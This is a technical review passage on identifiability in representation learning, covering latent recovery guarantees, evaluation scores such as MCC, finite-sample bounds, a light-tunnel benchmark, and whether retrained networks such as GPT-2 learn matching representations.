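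Latents are commonly used to find causal direction, which doesn't require knowing their scale or sign. Suppose x₁ causes x₂, with x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = x₁ + z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are independent. A researcher can find the direction by checking which latent is independent of which observed variable. Here x₁ is independent of z₂, while x₂ depends on both latents. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that this task is identifiable under componentwise recovery, since rescaling z₂ can't make it depend on x₁. If a 45-degree rotation mixes the latents, x₁ generally depends on both coordinates and the test fails.

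### Editing a coordinate

Researchers often demonstrate a learned representation by shifting one coordinate and generating a new image. Suppose one laboratory's coordinate is z₁ and another's is z₁³. If both start from an image with z₁ = 1 and add 1 to their own coordinate, the first gets an image with z₁ = 2 and the second gets one with z₁ = ∛2 ≈ 1.26. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that shifts of every size along every coordinate give the same results only if the leftover map is itself a shift. Even a change of scale breaks the agreement, although the laboratories could avoid this by each shifting the coordinate by one standard deviation and agreeing on the sign.

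*Beyond the Black Box* (2025) argues that componentwise recovery is enough for interpreting and controlling a generative model. It is enough for changing one concept while leaving the others alone, but not for also choosing the size of the change in advance.

Mixing with causal ancestors produces an asymmetry between reading and editing. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, prove that with linear mixing, one imperfect intervention per latent recovers each latent up to a linear function of itself and its ancestors. For linear causal models, such data can't do better. Suppose z₁ causes z₂ and the learned coordinates are

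ẑ₁ = z₁
ẑ₂ = z₂ + 3z₁.

Outcome A becomes (2, 7) and B becomes (1, 6). The first coordinate ranks the outcomes correctly on latent 1, but the second ranks A above B on latent 2, although B has more of it. For editing, the second coordinate is the safe one, because raising ẑ₂ by 1 raises z₂ by 1 and changes nothing else. Raising ẑ₁ by 1 while holding ẑ₂ fixed raises z₁ by 1 but also lowers z₂ by 3.

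To recover the ancestor relations, *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* also requires that an intervention on a latent have a detectable effect on certain of its children, even after they are combined linearly with other latents. Without this condition, the learned model may swap ancestor and descendant.

All these edits happen inside a model, and Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, ask how they correspond to actions in the world. They imagine a modeller who believes that X causes Y and so predicts that setting Y to 5 will not change the distribution of X. An experimenter does something that makes Y equal to 5, but X changes too. The modeller replies that the experimenter must have intervened on X as well. If only actions that leave X unchanged count as interventions on Y, no experiment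 can refute the model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, on this circular reading, every causal model that fits the observational data also counts as correct about interventions.

The same circularity can make a mixture of latents look like a single latent. Turning two lamps up equally changes the sum of their brightnesses but not their difference. This isn't evidence that the sum is a true latent. It is more informative to choose the action first, such as turning the red lamp's control, and then count how many learned coordinates change.

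### Measuring distances instead of coordinates

Some quantities stay the same under every leftover map, even if the coordinates are almost entirely arbitrary. *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) proves this for distances, angles and volumes measured through the mixing function.

Suppose a sensor reads x = z, and one model uses z as its latent while another uses z³. For three cases at z = 0, 1 and 2, the distances between consecutive cases are 1 and 1 in the first model's coordinates, but 1 and 7 in the second's. If we move gradually from one case to the next, convert every point on the way into a sensor reading, and add up the changes in the reading, both models give 1 and 1. With more latents, there are many paths between two cases, and the geodesic distance is the length of the shortest one, measured in the units of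 the observations.

Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different random seeds and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. They did this for handwritten digits, with a model that meets the theorem's conditions, and for photographs of faces, with a model that might not be injective. In both experiments, geodesic distances varied less between models than straight-line distances in the latent space did. According to the theorem, straight-line distances can be identifiable only if the surface formed by the model's outputs has no curvature.

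However, these distances depend on the units of measurement, and would change if the sensor reported the logarithm of brightness. They also don't divide the latent space into separate factors, and Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that their approach isn't immediately applicable to many causal questions. Distances are more useful to a biologist asking which cell types are similar than to one asking which process a drug affects.

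### Recovering only chosen concepts

A researcher who cares about a few properties of an image doesn't need all of its latents. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, define a simple concept as a weighted sum of latents, written ⟨a, z⟩, where the vector a holds the weights. The researcher has one unfiltered data set and several filtered ones, such as images that contain a dark red object. The filtering is noisy. For a concept with target value b, the filtered density is proportional to

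p(z)·q(b − ⟨a, z⟩),

where p is the unfiltered density and q is a normal density with mean 0 and variance σ². The log odds of a filtered image against an unfiltered one are then

−⟨a, z⟩²/(2σ²) + b⟨a, z⟩/σ² + a constant.

The Jacobian factor and p(z) have both cancelled, so latents that don't contribute to the concept drop out. The number of data sets needed therefore depends on the number of concepts. For n concepts, n + 2 data sets are typically enough, including the unfiltered one. In Rajendran and colleagues' example of five concepts in a system with 1,000 latents, their method needs about 7 data sets, whereas they estimate that recovering all the latents would take about 1,000.

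A data set can filter on several concepts at once, and the researcher doesn't have to know which ones. But for any two concepts, some data set must filter on the first without the second, and another on the second without the first. Otherwise, concepts that are always filtered together could stay mixed.

The theorem identifies each concept up to order, scale and a constant, which is enough to rank gambles once the sign of the scale is known. This precision comes from assuming that the noise in the filter is normal, which makes the log odds quadratic in the concept but not in its cube. If the people who select dark red objects make errors that are normally distributed on some other scale of redness, the method will recover that scale instead.

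In simulations with two to four concepts and three to eight latents, the average correlation between learned and true concepts was 0.86 to 0.98. These systems are far smaller than the one with 1,000 latents. Rajendran and colleagues also used their framework to steer a language model, Llama 7B, toward truthful answers, which raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 25.7% to 29.5%. That experiment assumed truthfulness was already a linear concept in the network, so it did not test the theorem.

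For time series, *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) aims to separate the latents relevant to a task from the rest at each time step.

### Mapping which latents stay mixed

Li, Pan and Bareinboim, in *Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems*, let the researcher choose which latents to separate. Their example is a recording of brain activity that depends on a patient's sleep, drug treatment and seizures. The drug affects the seizures, and an unobserved socioeconomic factor affects both sleep and treatment. Clinicians want to generate realistic recordings for different drugs without changing sleep, but they don't mind if the drug and the seizures stay mixed.

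Suppose three data sets differ only in the mechanism that produces seizures from the drug. If we subtract the first data set's log density from each of the other two, everything cancels except the terms for seizures given the drug. These terms don't involve sleep, so the derivative of each difference with respect to sleep is zero. This gives two linear equations for how the learned drug and seizure coordinates change with sleep. If the two equations differ enough, the only solution is that neither coordinate changes with sleep.

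The sleep coordinate may still depend on the drug. If it equals sleep plus drug, for example, raising the drug coordinate by 1 while holding the sleep coordinate fixed lowers actual sleep by 1. At this point the clinicians could safely read the drug coordinate, but they could not yet use it to generate recordings.

A fourth data set, from a perfect intervention on the drug, makes sleep independent of both the drug and the seizures. Li and colleagues use it to remove the remaining mixing between sleep and the other two latents, and to remove seizures from the drug coordinate. They record the result in a causal disentanglement map, a graph with an arrow from each true latent to every learned coordinate that may contain it. As a table, the final map is:

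| Learned coordinate | May contain sleep | May contain drug | May contain seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Yes | No | No |
| Drug | No | Yes | No |
| Seizures | No | Yes | Yes |

Editing the drug coordinate now leaves sleep alone, although it may change the seizures.

Li and colleagues' algorithm, CRID, works out such a map before anyone trains a model, so a laboratory could use it to decide which experiment to run next. It needs the causal graph of the latents and a list of which mechanisms differ between the data sets. If the graph is wrong, the map may be wrong too. The guarantee covers only the "no" entries. Li and colleagues have not shown that the algorithm finds every possible separation, so a "yes" may mean only that its rules could not exclude the mixing.

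## Recovering latents from finite data when assumptions fail

An identifiability theorem describes what researchers can learn about the latents from unlimited data if the theorem's assumptions hold and they find the best-fitting model. In practice, recovery can fail because there are too few samples, training stops at a poor solution, or the data violate an assumption. The score used to judge the result can also be misleading.

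The two-segment method for linear mixtures makes the differences easy to see, because it needs only covariance matrices. Suppose the sensors record two latents directly. Both latents have variance 1 in the first segment, and in the second their variances are 1 and 1.2. If their covariance in the second segment comes out as c instead of zero, the method turns its answer by an angle φ, where

tan 2φ = 2c / (1.2 − 1).

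With 100 samples, chance alone produces a covariance of about 0.1, which rotates the estimate by 22.5 degrees. With 10,000 samples, the chance covariance is about 0.01 and the error about 3 degrees. But if the latents themselves have a covariance of 0.1 in that segment, the assumption of independence is false, and the error stays at 22.5 degrees however many samples we collect. A stronger change between segments reduces the error in both cases. If the second variance rose to 4, a covariance of 0.1 would rotate the estimate by only 2 degrees.

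At 22.5 degrees, each learned coordinate still correlates at 0.92 with its latent in the first segment, which could be mistaken for success even though 15% of the coordinate's variance comes from the other latent. The answer here is computed from a formula, so training can't fail as it could with a neural network.

### What the scores measure

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares learned coordinates with known latents. It pairs them one to one so that the total correlation is as large as possible, then averages the absolute correlations:

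MCC = (1/d) · max over pairings π of Σⱼ |corr(zⱼ, ẑ_π(j))|

where d is the number of latents. Some papers use rank correlations, which a monotonic rescaling of a latent doesn't affect. The other common score, R², is the share of a latent's variance that a fitted predictor can explain from the learned coordinates. Like any successful decoding, a high R² from all the coordinates together can't establish componentwise recovery.

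Correlated latents inflate the MCC. Suppose z₁ and z₂ both have variance 1, and an algorithm returns ẑ₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and ẑ₂ = z₁ + 2z₂.

| Correlation between the latents | MCC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 |

The mixing is the same in every row. Joshi and colleagues prove that the MCC approaches 1 for linear mixtures as the correlation between latents approaches 1. (A coordinate such as z₁ − z₂, whose weights cancel, is an exception.)

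Causal links have a similar effect on R². Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, consider a learned coordinate that contains z₁ and nothing else. If z₂ = a·z₁ + e, this coordinate predicts z₂ with

R² = a²·Var(z₁) / (a²·Var(z₁) + Var(e)).

With a = 2 and both variances equal to 1, R² is 0.8, although the coordinate has perfectly isolated z₁.

They propose a different score, T-MEX. For each true latent, it uses a statistical test to check whether the learned coordinate still depends on that latent once the other true latents are known, then counts the results that disagree with the theory. In a simulation, they trained a model to recover only z₁, then made a second version by mixing z₂ and z₃ into its output.

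| Representation | R² for z₁ | R² for z₂ | R² for z₃ | T-MEX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.800 | 0.12 |
| Deliberately mixed | 0.939 | 0.542 | 0.663 | 2.00 |

Someone who chose the representation with the lowest R² for the unwanted latents would pick the mixed one. T-MEX ranks the representations correctly, and in the same simulation it also tracked the error in a causal effect estimated using the representation. But it requires the true latents, and a weak statistical test can miss a dependence.

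The number of coordinates also affects the MCC. Joshi and colleagues scored random numbers unrelated to the latents. When there were half as many coordinates as samples, the MCC was 0.83, because the pairing step picks out chance correlations. An encoder that returned only one of ten latents also got a perfect MCC, because the average covered only matched pairs. The MCC can also be too low. If an encoder represents an angle by its sine and cosine, the angle is fully recoverable, but neither coordinate alone matches it, so the MCC falls.

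### How fast the error shrinks

To judge whether 1,000 samples are enough, a laboratory needs finite-sample results, which give the rate at which the error shrinks and the quantities that slow that decrease. A limit theorem only describes what happens as the number of samples goes to infinity.

Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, proved the first such result for generalized contrastive learning, the method that tells real pairs (x, u) from shuffled ones. They write each true latent as a function of the learned coordinates and bound its second derivatives with respect to pairs of different coordinates. Leaving out several constants, the average squared size of these derivatives is at most of the order

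(1/σ²) · (C/√N + ν)^½

where N is the number of samples and C grows with the size of the network. The number ν measures how far the best network of that size falls short of the ideal classifier. The remaining quantity, σ, is the smallest singular value of the matrix in the Assumption of Variability, so it is close to zero when the auxiliary variable barely separates the latents.

If ν is zero, the bound shrinks as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. More samples can't remove a nonzero ν. A larger network reduces ν but raises C. In simulations with two latents and five segments, recovery improved as Lyu and Fu widened the network from 4 to 64 units per layer, and then got worse.

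The theorem assumes that training finds the best fit to the sample, so it doesn't cover optimization failures. The derivatives it bounds are also zero for every linear mixture, so a small bound doesn't by itself establish componentwise recovery. The equations in the proof also contain products of first derivatives, which would rule out linear mixing, but the theorem doesn't bound them.

A 2026 paper, *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, gives a much more favourable formula. To reach an MCC of 1 − ε with probability 1 − δ, the necessary and sufficient number of samples is supposed to be proportional to

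(d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²·Δ),

where Δ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how different two distributions are) between the latent distributions for any two values of u. The assumptions include a smooth loss, a network class of limited complexity, and a variance of the loss that shrinks near the best solution.

Two results give good reason to doubt this formula. It implies that the error falls as 1/√n, so going from 500 to 10,000 samples should divide the error by about 4.5, but the fitted trend in the best of the 15 training configurations tested implies a drop of less than 1%. By the paper's rule of thumb, 5,000 samples are also enough for an MCC of 0.90 with ten latents and Δ = 1, but a separate experiment with those values gave an MCC between 0.35 and 0.47.

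The paper attributes this to the training procedure. When training started near the true solution, more data reduced the error, but only from 0.576 to 0.513. The theory also has problems. The argument that fewer samples can't suffice relies on distinguishing latents that differ in sign, a difference the MCC ignores. Δ measures how far apart the segments are, not whether the latents change in different ways. In the earlier example where only the means of two normal latents changed, Δ is 2, but a rotation was still possible.

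### Few environments in the linear case

The results for linear models are better supported. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) study linear causal relations with linear mixing, x = Bz. With d latents, single-target interventions require about d environments. They prove that a number proportional to log d is enough if each intervention acts on several latents, even when the targets are unknown. No method can reduce this number by more than a constant factor, even with direct observations of the latents.

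In their model, an intervention fixes its targets at a constant value. The nonlinear guarantee of Buchholz and colleagues excludes such interventions, but here they are what makes the method work. Take six latents and four environments:

| Environment | Latents held fixed | Latents still varying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 6 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 1, 3, 5 |
| 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 4 |

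In each environment, the observations vary only in the directions of the latents that still vary. Environments 3 and 4 share only one such direction, which belongs to latent 1. The other pairs isolate the other five latents in the same way. Ten environments could separate up to 252 latents.

The proof has three conditions:

- For any two latents, some environment fixes the first but not the second, and another fixes the second but not the first.
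- There are also data without interventions, recorded under two noise settings, and the noise variances of different latents change by different factors between the two settings.
- The columns of B are not too close to being linearly dependent.

The noise doesn't have to be normally distributed. If B is well conditioned, the error in B per latent is of the order √(r·log(pn)/n), where n is the number of samples, p is the number of observed variables and r is the largest number of latents left varying in any environment. Halving the error takes about four times as much data. Lee and colleagues compare this with a 2024 result by Acartürk et al. for single-target interventions, where the error shrinks only as n^(−1/4). The method also recovers the whole causal graph with high probability if every non-zero causal weight exceeds a multiple of √(d²·log(pn)/n), so a weight half as large takes about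 four times as much data to detect.

The model has no measurement noise. With noise, the observations would vary a little in every direction even when a latent is fixed, so the theorem doesn't apply to ordinary sensor data. Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026), in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, do allow noise, but they assume that the researcher knows the causal graph and the targets, and that the columns of the mixing matrix are orthogonal. Their method corrects each noisy value y using the distribution of all the values:

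estimate = y + σ² · (slope of the log density at y)

where σ² is the noise variance. Suppose the values are normal with mean 0 and variance 5, and the noise variance is 1. A value of 3 then becomes 3 − 3/5 = 2.4. The method shares information across environments to estimate the slopes. On simulated data, including some based on a protein-signalling network, it recovered latents more accurately than the alternatives.

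### Testing three methods on the light tunnel

The light tunnel produces real images with known latents (three lamp colours and two filter angles). Gamella and colleagues tested two methods on 60,000 of these images from six environments. One environment had no intervention, and each of the other five shifted the mean of one input. They tested a third method on a separate sequence of 100,000 time steps. They chose the distributions and interventions to satisfy each method's assumptions, so that the real mixing function was the only intended violation.

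That function is simple, but its output contains some noise. The lamps flicker 2,000 times a second, the camera adds noise, and the relative strength of both effects depends on the filter angles. As a control, the researchers built a simulator that produces noise-free images and sensor readings from the same inputs, and ran every method on both the real and simulated data with five random seeds.

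| Method and score | Simulated data | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning: MCC | 0.891 | 0.285 |
| Contrastive learning: errors in the graph | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| CITRIS: average R² for the matching latent | 0.120 | 0.092 |
| CITRIS: highest R² for a wrong latent | 0.636 | 0.620 |

The contrastive method, by Buchholz and colleagues, uses one intervention per latent. It did fairly well on the simulated data but failed on the real data, where different seeds also produced very different graphs. Gamella and colleagues tried 54 combinations of training settings, and none raised the method's average score above 0.36. They conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing process. That is plausible, but the simulator also smooths out some of the reflections around the edge of the image, which are the only part that shows the separate filter angles. Adding noise to the simulated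 images would show whether noise alone could cause the failure.

CITRIS uses time order and a record of which input the experimenters acted on. It failed on both kinds of data, so the real mixing function can't be the main reason. Correlated latents can't explain its high scores for wrong latents either, because the researchers evaluated it on images with independently drawn inputs. They left out a model-selection step that the original work used and that requires the true latents, but scores computed during training showed no sign that this hurt the result. Training for twice as long didn't help.

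The multi-view method, by Yao, Xu and colleagues, looks for what two kinds of measurement have in common. The researchers paired the images first with readings of the lamp's current and brightness, which depend only on the three colours, and then with readings from a sensor for each filter angle. The method recovered the colours but not the angles, on both simulated and real data. In one run of the settings search, R² was 0.81 for red, 0.71 for green and 0.88 for blue, but 0.38 for each angle.

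The theory would suggest the opposite result. The current and brightness readings violate the assumption of injectivity, since different colour settings can give similar readings, while each angle sensor measures its angle almost perfectly. The failure was in the image encoder. When trained on labelled images, the same encoder predicted the angles with an R² of 0.993. The images therefore contained the information and the network could extract it, but it did not learn to do so without labels.

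Gamella and colleagues caution that a method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on harder ones, but might still fail elsewhere even if it succeeds here. For CITRIS and the multi-view method, they couldn't rule out a poor choice of architecture or too little data as causes of the poor results. They also favoured methods with public code, so the three methods they tested are not a random sample of the field.

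Corrections to the paper were published after discussions with Francesco Locatello and colleagues. They clarify that the mapping from inputs to images is injective, and fix an incorrect statement about the multi-view method's R² score. The corrected paper explains that R² for the angles needn't be near zero when the method recovers only the colours, because the inputs are correlated. In the run above, the colour block predicted the second angle with an R² of 0.64.

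As of December 2026, no published rerun of this test appears to show a newer method succeeding. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same tunnel data to estimate how the red lamp affects a light sensor, but its model receives the lamp settings as inputs, so it doesn't have to recover them. *CausalVerse* (2025) compares several methods on a wider range of scenes with known latents. Its images are realistic simulations, which are useful for controlled comparisons but leave out any noise their designers didn't think to include.

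Theory about small violations is also at an early stage. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) gives conditions under which a group of latents is still approximately recoverable when the assumed structure is wrong, but leaves approximate recovery of individual latents to future work. For most methods, simulation is the only way to find out how much a violation harms recovery.

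### Finding the cause of a failure

The tunnel results suggest an order for the checks.

1. Run the method on simulated data that satisfy every assumption, with the sample size planned for the real study. Before trusting the score, apply it to random numbers and to a deliberate mixture of the true latents. If the method fails, increase the sample size, and then try starting the training near the true solution. If only the better start helps, the problem is optimization.
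2. Repeat the run with several random seeds and compare the final losses as well as the latents. If the bad runs also have worse losses, training is getting stuck. If all runs reach the same loss but return different latents, the objective isn't telling the solutions apart, and longer training is unlikely to help.
3. Train the same encoder with labels, on real data if some are available. A low score means that the observations lack the information, the network can't extract it, or there are too few labelled examples. A high score, like the 0.993 for the filter angles, rules out these explanations but doesn't show that training without labels will work.
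4. Return to the simulation and break one assumption at a time, starting with a small violation and increasing it. For the tunnel, this would mean adding camera noise first, then restoring the reflections in a separate run, then doing both together. If a realistic amount of noise brings the contrastive method's MCC down from 0.89 to about 0.3, noise is a sufficient explanation. If the score barely moves, the cause is something else that differs between the simulator and the apparatus.

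## Testing whether retrained networks learn the same representation

Gamella and colleagues checked learned latents against the light tunnel's known settings, but nobody can do this for a language model. Researchers can instead train the same model again from a different random seed and test whether the two copies represent inputs in the same way. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. A representation is statistically identifiable if every optimal training run produces the same one, up to a stated class of maps. It is structurally identifiable if every optimal run recovers a particular latent of the process that generated the data.

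Ordinary regressions can agree with each other and still be wrong. Suppose that y = x², with x uniform between 0 and 1, and that several laboratories each fit a straight line. With enough data they all get y = x − 1/6, although the true relation isn't a line.

The same can happen in a network. Suppose the earlier sensors read x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₁ + z₂, where the two lamp brightnesses are now independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A linear autoencoder with one hidden unit must summarize both readings in a single number. It reconstructs them best by keeping their position along the direction in which they vary most, so every successful run learns some multiple of 1.38z₁ + 0.85z₂. The runs agree up to scale, but they all learn a mixture of the two brightnesses instead of isolating one lamp.

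Retrained networks rarely match exactly, so the definitions allow a tolerance. If f and f′ are the representations from any two optimal runs, near-identifiability means that some allowed map h satisfies

‖f(x) − h(f′(x))‖ ≤ ε

for almost every input x. For the structural version, the true latents take the place of one of the two runs. If two runs each come within δ of the truth after a rotation, they must be within 2δ of each other. Disagreement between optimal runs therefore counts against a structural claim, but agreement doesn't establish one. A candidate goal variable that turns up in every copy, for instance, may only accompany the real goal.

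### Models that score outputs by an inner product

The theorem by Roeder and colleagues covers models of the form

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′)).

In a language model such as GPT-2, x is the text so far and y is a possible next token (a word or part of a word). The vector f(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, and g(y) contains the final-layer weights for that token. Many image classifiers have the same form.

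Suppose f(x) = (1, 1) and g(y) = (3, 1), so the score is 3 + 1 = 4. If we double the first coordinate of f and halve the second, f becomes (2, 0.5). If we do the opposite to g, it becomes (1.5, 2), and the score is still 3 + 1 = 4. We can also mix the coordinates by replacing f with (f₁ + f₂, f₂) = (2, 1) and g with (g₁, g₂ − g₁) = (3, −2), which gives 6 − 2 = 4 again.

In general, any invertible matrix A can turn f into Af and g into (Aᵀ)⁻¹g without changing a prediction. Adding the same vector to every g(y) has no effect either, because it raises all the scores for a given text equally. By the theorem, these are the only changes that leave every prediction alone, provided the outputs are diverse enough. The proof takes two models with M-dimensional representations that assign the same probabilities to everything:

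1. For two outputs a and b, divide p(a | x) by p(b | x). The sums in the denominators cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is f(x)ᵀ(g(a) − g(b)).
2. The second model has the same ratio, so f′(x)ᵀ(g′(a) − g′(b)) = f(x)ᵀ(g(a) − g(b)).
3. Do this for M pairs of outputs, and collect the difference vectors as the columns of matrices L and L′. Then L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x).
4. If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x). The same matrix relates the two representations for every x.

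The diversity condition requires M such pairs, and therefore at least M + 1 outputs. With a two-dimensional representation, two labels give only one difference vector. If it is (1, 0), the second coordinate of f doesn't affect the predictions and could be anything. Language models meet the condition easily, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a representation of roughly a thousand dimensions.

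The proof does not model a process that generated the text, so the guarantee is statistical. The guarantee also covers only the last hidden layer, and two networks whose representations agree there may still compute them with different circuits.

In 2020, Roeder and colleagues tested the theorem using the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if two representations are linear functions of each other and 0 if they are linearly unrelated. In a simulation with 18 classes and two dimensions, the correlation rose to nearly 1 during training. In image models, it rose with the amount of data and the width of the network. They also compared four published GPT-2 models on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were more alike across models than three earlier layers were. That fits the theorem, but the theorem doesn't strictly apply here because the models differ in size, so their representations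 have different numbers of dimensions.

### When predictions are close but not equal

Two training runs never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' output distributions can be arbitrarily small while their representations are far from linearly related.

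A small version of their construction has four labels and two dimensions. In the first model, the vectors g for labels A, B, C and D have length ρ and point east, north, west and south. Each image's f has length 1 and points the same way as its label's g. The second model swaps the positions of B and C, for both the label vectors and their clusters of images. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other, because linear maps keep opposite vectors opposite. The A and C images are opposite each other in the first model but at right angles in the second.

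With ρ = 3, both models give an A image a 90.7% probability of being A. The first model gives B 4.5% and C 0.2%, and the second gives B 0.2% and C 4.5%. The KL divergence between their predictions is 0.13. With ρ = 10, both models give A a probability of 99.99%, and the divergence falls to about 0.0005. The image vectors are the same as before, and their mean canonical correlation is still 0.5. KL divergence weights each discrepancy by the label's probability, so a disagreement about which wrong label is second most likely adds very little to it.

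In the simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening the label vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001. Therefore, if each input has only one correct label, two classifiers can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have very different representations.

A similar rearrangement occurred in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Two runs of the same network had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their two-dimensional representations was only 0.55. In one run the truck cluster lay between the automobile and ship clusters, and in the other it lay between the automobile and horse clusters. The experiment shows that nearly equal performance doesn't guarantee similar representations. It is weaker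 evidence that networks with close predictions can have different representations, because the KL divergence between the two runs was about 1.1, which isn't small. Two dimensions also leave each cluster with only two neighbours, so the clusters can easily end up in a different order.

### Distances that do guarantee similarity

Nielsen and colleagues therefore propose a distance based on log probabilities, so that unlikely labels count too. They divide each model's log probabilities by a measure of their spread, then calculate how much the difference between the models varies across inputs and across labels. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the representation. Dissimilarity can't exceed about 1 in practice, so with two dimensions the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.25. The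 two CIFAR-10 runs were about 1.55 apart, too far for the bound to be informative. In simulations, widening the networks from 16 to 256 units made both their predictions and their representations more similar.

A simpler distance appears in a follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. It is the root mean square difference d between the two models' scores, after subtracting each input's average score. The guarantee is

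mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ),

where μ is the variance of one model's scores in the least variable of the M directions they occupy. In the four-label example, d² is 2ρ² and μ is ρ², so the bound is 0 for every ρ. It correctly gives no assurance of similarity, however small the KL divergence becomes.

If both models give every output a probability of at least τ, d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't be more than 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million and the bound is loose.

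This matters for distillation, in which engineers train a small network to copy a large one, usually by minimizing the KL divergence between their predictions. The small network can match the large network's predictions and still lose concepts that a linear classifier could read from the large one. In experiments by Nielsen and colleagues, small networks trained to match the large network's scores instead kept more of its linear structure.

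### A loss that barely registers an error

A related problem is how well masked prediction, which trains models to fill in hidden parts of a text or image, determines the distribution of the data. To measure this, Cai and Shi (2026) define an identifiability modulus in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*. It is the largest possible error in the distribution when the loss is within ε of its best value. If the modulus is zero at ε = 0, the distribution is identifiable in the usual sense. How fast the modulus grows with ε determines whether a nearly optimal loss guarantees a small error in the distribution.

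Suppose half of the documents in a collection are computer code and half are prose, but a model puts the share of code at 75%. When no words are visible, the model's predictions are wrong. If the visible words favour code by a million to one, the true probability of code is 0.999999 and the model's is 0.9999997, so its predictions of the hidden words are almost as good as they would be with the correct share. Cai and Shi call this mode blindness. When large visible contexts make the type of document clear, the extra loss from a wrong share falls exponentially with the amount of visible text.

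The remedy is to use some masks that hide almost every position. In one simulation with 63 positions, the model started with a share of 40% when the true share was 50%. With at least 31 positions always visible, halving the error would in theory take about 1.1 billion training steps, and no run did it within 100,000. When 10% of the masks left only one position visible, ordinary gradient descent halved the error in 776 steps, compared with a predicted 770.

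These results concern the distribution a model learns, not its hidden layers. But they show that a second run with the same low loss is weak evidence about any property that has little effect on the loss.

### Earlier layers

Interpretability researchers often study layers well before the last one, where the inner-product theorem doesn't apply. Split a network into an early part f and a later part g, and suppose two runs compute the same overall function, so that g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)). If g′ is invertible on its outputs, the early layers are related by

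f′(x) = g′⁻¹(g(f(x))).

Without further limits, this map could be almost any smooth invertible function. Nelson and colleagues limit it by assuming that the later part is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The map between the two early layers then changes distances by at most (1 + L)². A map that preserves all distances is a rigid motion (a combination of rotation, reflection and shift), and a map that nearly preserves them must be close to one. The two early layers therefore match, after the best rigid motion, to within

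ε = c·√(2L + L²)·Δ.

Here Δ is the largest distance between any two representations, and c depends only on the number of dimensions.

The bound is very loose. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so ε is smaller than Δ only if L is below about 0.0014. The later layers would have to preserve distances to within about 0.14% for the theorem to rule out an error as large as the whole representation. The theorem also assumes that the later layers never merge two different representations, and a classifier that discards details it doesn't need violates this assumption.

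For language models, the argument has a further gap. Nelson and colleagues use the last hidden layer as the theorem's output, but retrained networks are guaranteed to match at that layer only up to an invertible linear map. This map can stretch distances by any amount, so the argument needs a limit on it as well. Using the scores as the output would avoid this problem, because the predictions determine the scores up to a constant for each text, but the final weights would then have to preserve distances too.

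The qualitative prediction did better in a test. Nelson and colleagues trained 60 pairs of small autoencoders on handwritten digits, using an activation function adjustable from sharply bent to straight. After they removed 11 poorly trained pairs, the mismatch within pairs shrank towards zero as the decoders came closer to preserving distances. The autoencoders didn't reconstruct the digits perfectly, so two runs could match closely without fully capturing the data.

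### Removing the rotation with ICA

The coordinates of the two runs still differ by a rotation. Nelson and colleagues remove it by applying linear ICA to each network separately, after transforming the coordinates to be uncorrelated with variance 1. ICA picks the axes along which the values look least like a normal distribution. If its criterion has one clear optimum, both runs end up with nearly the same axes, apart from order and sign. This doesn't require the underlying variables to be independent, so reproducible axes aren't necessarily the true latents.

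The table shows the average mismatch between two trained networks, as a fraction of the largest distance between representations. The masked autoencoders are image models that fill in hidden patches.

| Pair of networks | Matching coordinates only | Best rigid map | Best linear map | ICA, then matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M language models | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
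| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

The rigid and linear maps come from comparing the two networks on the same inputs, whereas ICA uses only one network at a time. ICA still achieves 25% to 59% of the best rigid map's improvement.

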